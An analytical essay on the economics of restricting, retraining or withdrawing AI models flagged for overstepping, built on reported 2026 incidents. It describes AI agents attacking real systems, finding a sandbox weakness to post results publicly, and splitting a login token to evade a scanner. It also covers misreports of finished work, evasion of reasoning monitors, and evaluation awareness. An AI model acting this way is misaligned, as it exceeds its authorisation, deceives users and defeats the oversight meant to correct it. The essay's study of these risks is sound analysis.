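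OpenAI tried to correct for this by leaving out tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This is mildly reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower the measured rate. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded will look safer than it is. But a model may also attack a simulated target because it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra result.

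The second possibility is only partly reassuring, because models can be wrong about what is real. In one of the incidents described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

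More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real ones. That was in April, before GPT-6 Astra was released. AISI used related software to test Astra, which sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

### The harm from each act

The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how large *H* can be. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Much of the harm fell on another company, so a developer that counts only its own repair bills and legal costs will underestimate *H*.

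A few rare events probably account for most of the average. Suppose a million jobs produce 630 serious acts, of which 629 cost $1,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average is about $80,000, almost all of it from one act. A developer that observed only the smaller ones would estimate *H* at $1,000, about 80 times too low. Near misses are therefore useful evidence. In July, AISI's own test agents tried to deceive people on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

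*H* also depends on what the model can do. AISI tested models on a simulated company network that it had built with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the difference in results suggests that a newer model could overstep less often than an older one and still do more damage.

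Limiting the length of unattended runs could reduce the worst harm considerably. GPT-6 Astra's median run on that network took 42.6 hours, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A two-hour limit would have stopped all of these early, provided the agent couldn't resume. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 15.4 hours on the same network, so a limit that works for one model may be too long for the next. Agents can also pass work on, as in AISI's July incident, when one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

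### What customers use instead

The predecessor, which many customers will use instead, also oversteps. The risk removed is therefore the difference between the two models' risks.

Risk removed = *N* × (*p*₁*H*₁ − *s* × *p*₀*H*₀)

The subscript 1 marks the new model and 0 the predecessor, and *s* is the share of the new model's jobs that customers would give to the predecessor instead. The estimates here assume that customers would move all of those jobs from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol (*s* = 1) and that an act by either model does the same harm. At AISI's rates, withholding Astra would remove 78% of the serious acts, because Sol would still commit 6.3 for every 29.2 by Astra. At the rates from OpenAI's coding simulation, withholding Astra would more than double the number of serious acts, from about 630 to 1,350 per million jobs.

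On OpenAI's figures, withholding Astra increases the number of serious acts if more than 47% of the jobs move to Sol. It could still reduce total harm if Astra's acts were, on average, more than about 2.1 times as harmful as Sol's. The results on AISI's defended network make that plausible. A developer that doesn't test the predecessor under the same conditions can't tell whether withholding the new model makes customers safer.

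Customers who stay on the predecessor raise *s* in the risk estimate and also raise *k*, the share of agent revenue that the developer keeps. A restriction that costs the developer little because customers keep running agents on the old model may remove little risk for the same reason. Customers who move to a rival's agents raise the commercial cost, and the harm they face depends on the rival's model.

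### What narrowing leaves in place

A model can misreport its work without any tools. In OpenAI's coding simulation, the less serious flags (severity 1 or 2) often involved overstated confidence or claims of success that the work didn't support. These flags appeared on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, far more often than the serious ones. Users can't reliably uncover this by questioning the model, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating in tests when asked.

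Removing a tool can create an opportunity for misreporting. One of OpenAI's tests asks the model a question that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the model discloses this in its answer. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. A model sold without web search is in a similar position when a customer asks for today's prices. The developer can reduce the risk by telling the model which tools it lacks, but should still test the restricted version for honesty before selling it.

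If the developer restricts agentic features only in its own app, a customer can still use the API to build software that takes commands from the model's replies and runs them. Switching off the API's built-in support for tools makes this harder, but the model can still write commands as ordinary text. To limit such use, the developer would have to forbid it and monitor for it, or keep the model off the API.

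Agents that customers build may also lack protections that the developer's own products have. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. In simulated office work, Sol had an unintended outcome in 8.0% of tests with the policy and 18.8% without it. For Astra, the figures were 3.0% and 3.4%. If a restriction pushes customers from the developer's app to agents they build themselves, *N* may hardly fall and *p* may rise.

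Training, testing and everyday use inside the company also continue, and may grow if researchers get the computing capacity that a restriction frees.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 show how much this internal activity matters. In every case where public evidence establishes what the agents were doing, they were being tested.

| Incident | Where it arose | Would withholding customer features have prevented it? |
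|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI's internal cyber tests | No |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Not established | Only if a customer was using the agent |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Cyber tests with an accidental internet connection | No |
| AISI's live-internet runs, July | Government cyber tests | No |

The Hugging Face breach began during tests of several models' hacking ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes it mainly to a highly capable internal research model, which OpenAI described in an update (2026) as a prototype it had never intended to release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Removing every agentic feature from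 OpenAI's products that month would not have stopped any of these agents. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, also mentions earlier incidents during training, which a restriction on customers would not have affected either.

Much less is known about the Medicare case. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal and accessed public and non-public files. It is unclear from Help Net Security's account whether the agent was in training, being tested or working for a customer. Withholding agentic features might have prevented the break-in if a customer was running the agent through OpenAI's own products, but it would have made no difference otherwise.

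Anthropic's incidents involved four Claude models and seven runs. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is substantial evidence about the company's own tests and training, but Anthropic did not design the search to measure how customers' agents behave.

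Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that Claude Code's filter on autonomous actions would have blocked two. Customers were therefore using better-protected models than the ones in Anthropic's tests. Withholding features from customers would have prevented some of the safer runs without affecting the more dangerous ones.

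AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Ten of its 122 runs included unauthorised acts against real people or organisations. Nine of these came from 43 runs of Mythos 5, and one came from 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI notes that these configurations were not on sale and that it has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

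These cases show that the worst known damage came from activity that a restricted release does not affect. Better isolation would have done more to prevent it. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The cases do not show that customer use is safe, because testers keep full transcripts and search them after an incident, while a customer may never notice that an agent read a file it should not have read.

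### The case for narrowing

Even with these limits, narrowing has a strong advantage when the developer knows little about *p* and *H*. It works at once, and the developer can switch the feature back on if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a leaked file or a deleted database may be impossible to recover. Because estimates of the rate differ by a factor of hundreds, it makes sense to start by risking the mistake that is easier to undo, which is withholding a feature unnecessarily. This argument is strongest for features that the predecessor lacks, because customers can't take the same risk by using the older model.

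A restricted release can also produce evidence that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, showed its most worrying behaviour only once employees were using it under monitoring. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but long, networked runs were hard to test in that time. The institute argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

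A small group of customers can generate useful data quickly. A developer needs roughly 30,000 jobs on each model to distinguish a rate of 0.063% from one of 0.135% with reasonable confidence. A thousand customers who each run ten jobs a day would supply that many in three days. Very rare acts may account for most of the expected harm, but ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million jobs without a single case, or 300 days at the same pace.

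The quality of the monitoring also limits the quality of the data. When Anthropic tried its new offline monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, though its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A developer that plans to learn from a restricted release should first test its monitors on known failures.

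What the developer learns depends on how it narrows the release. If it removes the browser for everyone, it gets no new evidence about how the model behaves with a browser, however long the restriction lasts. It could instead let a thousand closely monitored customers keep the browser, accepting some risk from those customers so that it can measure the behaviour it was worried about.

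## Choosing what to withhold: the restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted models in 2026, by user, function or autonomy, which gives some evidence of what each kind of restriction costs. In most of these cases, however, the companies feared misuse by a customer who wanted to attack someone, whereas a flagged model may do harm while acting for a customer who never asked for it.

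### Fewer users

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time for coding and agentic work, and withheld it from everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the recipients were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their code. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its ability to attack software, not because the company's scaling policy required it.

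Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 participants. Many may have paid very little, so the list price is poor evidence of what customers would have spent.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that participants had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and announces that the project is adding about 150 organisations. According to LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Mythos 5 succeeded the preview model a week later. By then, Anthropic had kept its best model from nearly all its customers for about nine weeks.

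Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included those nine weeks. Customers could still buy its public models, and evidently did; by June these included Opus 4.8. This suggests that *k*, the share of agent revenue that survives a restriction, can be fairly high. But revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos Preview had been on general sale. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to offer such a large model to everyone.

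Google's restriction was much shorter. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and offered it first through Fairwind, its programme for cyber defenders. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Fairwind vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share that access. The programme favours organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. On 13 October, Google made Argon generally available to developers and to paying subscribers of the Gemini app, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

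Google gave up 13 days of general sales. It may have given up more revenue through Argon's introductory prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, which are half the later prices. At the same volume, 26 days at half price cost as much revenue as 13 days with no sales. The comparison is crude because a low price, unlike a delay, attracts customers, but it suggests that a two-week restriction costs no more than many ordinary commercial decisions.

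A restricted start can also help sales. Google set up Fairwind for a trusted group of its cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, so early access gives a company one more reason to buy cloud services from Google. According to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model product, gave two other reasons for the restricted start: it increased Google's confidence in the rollout and put the model in defenders' hands sooner.

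A developer can limit who uses a model through user accounts, without having to recognise dangerous requests, but vetting users is slow. After two months, Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cyber tools.

Vetting customers works much better against misuse than against agents acting without authorisation. It screens out likely attackers, so it reduces misuse by more than it reduces use. But an honest customer's agent can take unauthorised actions as often as anyone else's. If vetted customers would supply 2% of the jobs, the developer has to give up the other 98% to cut unauthorised acts by 98%.

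The choice of first users could even increase the harm each act causes. For most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Such organisations are sensible first users of a model that outsiders might misuse, since they have the most to defend, but it is worrying to have them try out a model that exceeds its permissions unless it works only on isolated copies of their code. A developer with a flagged model would do better to start with customers who can easily restore their systems and accept close monitoring.

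### Fewer functions

Anthropic later found a way to sell the same level of capability to ordinary customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Fable is for general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for security teams and life scientists who pass Anthropic's verification. Anthropic had used this arrangement for earlier versions, but a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 interrupted it.

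Fable 5.1 declined some risky requests and handed others to Anthropic's Opus models, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. A hand-off gives the customer an answer, though from a weaker model, and presumably lets Anthropic keep the sale.

For most work, the safeguards seem to make little difference to customers. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Fable also scored 89.3% on part of a computer-use test, ahead of the OpenAI and Google models in the same comparison, so its buyers still get a very strong agent with its tools intact.

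These are Anthropic's own results. The company published cybersecurity and protein design scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, and the gap is probably widest in those areas. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has complained about a related problem on another test, Agents' Last Exam, saying that Fable's score omitted nine tasks that a fallback model had run. OpenAI is a competitor, but a customer whose task goes to the fallback model does get weaker performance than the headline score implies.

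Verified customers give up some privacy in return for looser safeguards. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is preparing a system to monitor data that customers store themselves, and in the meantime some security customers with existing no-retention agreements can keep them. Price is less of a barrier than it was, since Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 for input and $40 for output, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

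OpenAI divided access similarly in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The version for broad release performs defensive tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions. Other defenders can apply for looser limits through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for vetted security organisations.

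To enforce the limits, OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, runs classifiers on its traffic and looks for abuse afterwards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around the company's rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and later checks would have to catch the prompts that Astra didn't refuse, about one in 12.

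The same safeguards also interfere with legitimate work, as OpenAI warned before Astra's release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on frontier models. At the time, OpenAI was expanding Daybreak and introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of Sol for vetted defenders.

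In an internal test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response. It acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae. At launch, only a smaller group approved for a tier called Daybreak Red could use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, so other security researchers who upgraded could get a less useful product despite the model's greater capability.

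Other customers had little reason to mind, because GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than its predecessor for input and output, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the two models equally on agentic coding. The price cut makes it hard to judge the effect of the cyber limits from later sales. OpenAI now needs 25% more usage to earn the same revenue, and a shortfall could come from lost security customers or from demand that grew too slowly.

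### The rush for GPT-6 Astra

Demand for GPT-6 Astra was high despite its cyber limits. On 10 September, a week after launch, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 Pro subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who called demand "unprecedented" and said that this plan put the most strain on the company's systems. Existing subscribers could renew, and OpenAI kept selling API access, the $100 Pro plan and its other subscriptions, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI stoppar nya Pro-kunder efter GPT-6-rusningen*.

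Both reports depend on OpenAI's own statements, but these are easier to believe because turning away people who want to pay $200 a month is expensive. The shortage is weaker evidence about revenue, because subscribers pay a flat fee and Astra can use up their allowances faster than Sol did. Some of the shortage may have come from heavier use that brought in no extra money.

Osmonbekov suggests that computer use helps explain the load. If so, customers were coming for a feature that the cyber limits hardly affected. If OpenAI had withheld computer use instead, it would have removed the model's best-known feature but freed capacity for the subscribers it was turning away, so the loss that week would have been smaller than usual.

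When OpenAI launched Astra, only organisations with Daybreak access could use it. Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, filled the replies to OpenAI staff with complaints, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Altman apologised within hours, and subscribers got access within days. Neither that account nor TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* mentions people cancelling.

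It isn't clear that safety was the reason for the delay. TechRadar links the staggered release to Astra's hacking ability, while Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI wanted time to add computing capacity. Both could be true, but a developer short of capacity has a commercial reason to start small, so a limited launch is weak evidence that the company was willing to give up revenue for safety.

### Less autonomy

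OpenAI once restricted a model's autonomy because of how it behaved, but it was an internal model with no paying customers. This was the long-running model that the company paused and later restored to a limited group. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by working alone for very long periods, and it was just as persistent in trying to get past obstacles that had been put there deliberately.

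In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

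In another incident, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected a login token and blocked it. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Approving actions one at a time may not be enough, because each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that follows the whole session. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the work and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. The response therefore combined narrowing and retraining, and the published account doesn't separate their effects.

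To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. That rating seems too low in at least one case, where the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, and the command timed out before it could run. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

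The restriction affected OpenAI's researchers, who lost access for a time and then had to put up with interruptions. OpenAI had made the first version of the monitor cautious by design and later tuned it to interrupt less. For a paying customer, such interruptions would reduce the main benefit of a long run. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of hours, it will stop about 18% of ten-hour jobs at least once, and a job that stops at midnight may wait until morning.

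A fixed limit on running time is simpler than monitoring and doesn't depend on spotting bad behaviour, but it rules out the longest jobs. Monitoring preserves more of the product, but only while it works. It may become harder. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A monitor that also checks actions doesn't rely on that reasoning alone.

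Developers have generally used monitoring to allow models more autonomy rather than to limit the autonomy they sell. Before OpenAI expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it built Control Room, a central system that watches the model's tasks and can stop them. Google said it was working on similar monitoring for Argon before the wider release. Argon can also write up to a million tokens at a time, up from 64,000, which Google said lets it finish longer tasks in a single run.

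### Misuse and overstepping

The restricted releases look similar from outside, but the companies had different worries and almost always left the agentic features on.

| Model | What the company withheld | Main concern | Agentic features for those with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, from all but vetted organisations | Misuse | On |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The whole model, from most customers for 13 days | Misuse | On |
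| Claude Fable 5.2 | Risky help with cybersecurity and biology | Misuse | On |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | Misuse | On |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | More cyber functions than before | Misuse | On |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal access, then unmonitored runs | The model's own behaviour | On, with monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | The model's own behaviour | Never released |

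GPT-6 Astra is a slightly mixed case. OpenAI told Axios that its extra safety work was also meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. But OpenAI considered Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and sold Astra with computer use and long runs. OpenAI held back the functions that would be most useful to an attacker.

Cyber limits remove some of the risk from a model that oversteps. When Anthropic studied its own incidents, it found that a classifier can block an attack whether the customer or the model initiated it. But a cyber filter won't detect an agent that deletes the wrong folder, pays the wrong invoice or emails a client without permission.

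Restricting cyber functions costs a developer less than restricting agents, mostly because cyber restrictions affect only security work, while a propensity to overstep affects every unattended task. Suppose that security work supplies 3% of a developer's revenue, which is a guess, and that the developer loses 25% of that by restricting cyber functions. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, the loss would be about $130 million. If agents supply half of revenue and the developer again loses 25% of that, the loss would be $2.1 billion, or nearly 17 times as much.

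The commercial success of Fable and GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence that a developer could withhold agentic features cheaply. Their makers restricted a specialised activity and kept selling the main product. Mythos Preview is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic withheld all of the model's capabilities, including agentic ones, and customers kept buying the older models, although this lasted only nine weeks.

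None of these companies sold a model with its agentic features switched off because of the model's own behaviour. A developer could do this by capping the length of runs or leaving out a tool without giving the reason, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that nobody has tried it. But without a public example, estimates of the commercial cost have to come from cases that differ from this one in important ways.

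OpenAI twice had an opportunity to release a model without its agentic features. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely; ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes that model as more deceptive than earlier versions. OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 in Codex and ChatGPT Work while it investigated the cause of a known fault in the model's reporting. Both models gave unreliable accounts of their work, and removing tools does little to fix that, which may explain why OpenAI didn't withhold only the agentic features.

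If a model's main fault is overstepping, its developer could adapt Anthropic's hand-off by using the new model for ordinary questions and sending any task that needs tools or a long unattended run to the predecessor. This should be easier to enforce than Fable's safeguards, because the software can detect whether a task uses a tool and doesn't have to judge whether a question about computer security is harmless.

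## Pricing the alternatives: retraining and withdrawal

Handing agent tasks to the predecessor lets a developer sell a flagged model quickly, but the new model will still overstep once the developer restores its tools. Retraining and withdrawal deal with the model itself. They tend to go together, because developers usually keep a flagged model off sale while retraining it, and those that withdraw a model usually want to sell a better-behaved version later. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later.

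### What retraining costs

To retrain a model, the developer has to find the cause of the fault, build practice tasks that provoke it, train the model on them and test the result. This takes computing capacity and staff, but the largest cost is probably the delay. The table gives rough costs for one six-week attempt at a company of Anthropic's size in the third quarter of 2026.

| Cost | Assumption | Six-week attempt |
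|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2% of the company's computing budget | $90 million |
| Staff | 100 people at $1 million a year each | $12 million |
| Delay | $1.4 billion a quarter, the middle estimate for withholding agentic features | $650 million |

The computing and staff figures are guesses, but the true total would have to be more than six times the estimate to match the cost of the delay. The extra cash spent on computing could also be close to zero. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, and The Indian Express reports that it owes most of this money even if it uses little of the capacity. A company in that position can retrain on machines that would otherwise have served the new model's customers.

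Retraining can also fail. If each attempt costs *c* in computing and staff and *d* in delay, and works with probability *q*, the developer needs 1/*q* attempts on average.

Expected cost = (*c* + *d*) / *q*

With the table's figures, the expected cost is about $940 million if an attempt has an 80% chance of working and $1.5 billion if it has a 50% chance. Because delay is so expensive, trying two fixes at once can save money. Two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, give a 75% chance that at least one works and cut the expected cost from $1.5 billion to $1.1 billion, even though the developer pays for computing and staff twice. Two fixes for the same fault are rarely independent, so the real saving would be smaller.

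The formula leaves out any loss of capability. A model that learns to ask permission more often may also ask when it doesn't need to, and customers will give it less work. If agents bring in half of $17.0 billion a quarter, a 5% fall in agent work reduces revenue by $425 million every quarter until the next model arrives. A developer could easily lose more from that decline than it spent on the retraining.

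A developer that relies on monitoring instead of retraining has a recurring cost too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all tool use by outside customers of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". This cost grows with every job, while retraining is mostly a one-time expense. But OpenAI treats monitoring as an added protection alongside alignment training, so a cautious developer may have to pay for both.

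AI systems that take over more of the research could reduce the staff cost. They would save much more if they got the work done sooner, since each week of delay costs about as much as all the computing and staff for the attempt.

### What withdrawal costs

A developer that withdraws a model before launch loses the extra sales it would have made. The earlier formula still works if 1 replaces *a* + *b*, because chat customers miss the upgrade too. Most of them would probably stay on the predecessor, so withholding the whole model might not cost much more than withholding its agentic features. The calculation excludes money already spent on training, since no decision can recover it.

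Withdrawing a model after launch also disrupts customers' work. A company that moves its agents to a new model adjusts its instructions, automatic checks and approval rules to suit that model, and has to test them again if the model is withdrawn. If 10,000 businesses each spend 100 hours on this at $100 an hour, the total cost is $100 million. The developer doesn't pay this directly, but some of those customers may hesitate to adopt its next model.

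Reputation is harder to price because withdrawal can improve or damage it. A company that holds back a model shows that it acts on its test results, but also admits that it built a model that misbehaves. Customers who notice only the admission may worry about the models still on sale.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra in ways that customers would have noticed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to give up early.

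The model had also become worse in two other ways. It sometimes continued a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky. It also sometimes misled users about what it had done. The Free Press Journal reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal story did not name. The press accounts give no failure rates, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a launch over a slight decline or a severe one.

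Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The two conflict because the right response depends on the kind of obstacle. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 jobs. In 80, the obstacle is a technical problem, such as a program that crashes, and the customer wants the agent to keep trying. In the other 20, somebody put the obstacle there on purpose, such as a block on a website, and the agent should stop and ask.

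| Model | Gives up too early | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes on 60% of the time, whatever the obstacle | 32 jobs | 12 jobs |
| Pushes on 90% of the time, whatever the obstacle | 8 jobs | 18 jobs |
| Pushes on against 90% of technical problems and 10% of deliberate limits | 8 jobs | 2 jobs |

If the model can't tell the obstacles apart, training it to persist also trains it to overstep. If it can, the developer can have most of the persistence without the overstepping. So the trade-off Jain described is real, but its severity depends on how well the model recognises a limit. GPT-6 Astra gives some reason for optimism, since OpenAI found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope although it was also far more capable. (AISI's supply-chain test, in which Astra did much worse than Sol, is a reason for caution.)

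The trade-off does less to explain the misleading reports, because an agent can work hard for hours and then describe accurately what it did. One possible cause is a grader that, during training, gives high marks to reports that make the work sound finished. The model may then learn both to finish more work and to claim that it has finished when it hasn't. If so, the remedy would be to grade each report against the record of the agent's actions, which shouldn't make the agent do less work.

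OpenAI's plan to retrain the same base model, the product of the long first stage of training, saves much time and computing, but it works best if the fault arose in the later stages. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes at every stage, starting with the data mix in the first. If GPT-6.1's faults began in that first stage, further training might have hidden them without removing them.

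The timing made a release unusually risky. OpenAI had recently revealed more than 50 cases in which its agents posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Another incident, caused by a model that OpenAI knew to be worse than its predecessor, would have been very damaging. The decision is therefore only moderate evidence that OpenAI would give up a launch over the same faults when it was under less scrutiny.

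OpenAI also holds the models it sells to a higher standard than those it uses internally. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models OpenAI never planned to release. Jain said the company wants development to be safe in both settings but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

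### The cost of the delay

GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 had launched on 1 October, customers would have had it for 47 days before its replacement arrived; a launch on 31 October would have given them only 17.

OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol performed close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost, which gave customers a reason to stay with OpenAI. But a customer who moved all their work from Astra to Sol would have had to buy about five times as much usage to keep OpenAI's revenue the same.

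The available revenue reports can't show what the delay cost, because they describe sales from before the shelving could have affected them. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Press reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. The two figures also may not measure quite the same thing, since they imply a rise of nearly three quarters in under seven weeks.

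OpenAI's loss can be roughly estimated from its revenue. At $70 billion a year, it takes in about $190 million a day, or $3.3 billion over 17 days and $9.0 billion over 47. In the middle case for Anthropic, agents supplied half of revenue, and withholding a new model's agentic features lost a quarter of that half. At the same percentages, OpenAI would lose $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion in revenue, or about half as much after subtracting the costs of serving customers.

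That estimate is probably too high. Coding agents seem to supply a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's, and if OpenAI's September shortage of computing capacity lasted into October, a new model would have brought in demand that the company couldn't serve. But the estimate also leaves out chat customers who might have paid for better writing, and any customers who left permanently.

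Investors' opinion of the company may matter more than a few weeks of sales. In late September, the day after the shelving, press reports put OpenAI's target valuation at about $1.4 trillion. In November, Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The difference, about $150 billion, is more than a hundred times the highest estimate of lost revenue. The shelving shouldn't be blamed for all of it, because OpenAI also paused training and disclosed more incidents that autumn, and a company's opening target is often higher than the price it gets. But if the shelving caused even 1% of the fall, shareholders lost more on paper than OpenAI lost in sales.

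Retraining may not account for all of the delay. OpenAI had also halted training on its most powerful models in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and had only recently resumed when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI called the shelving a separate matter, but the pause could have held up work on the replacement.

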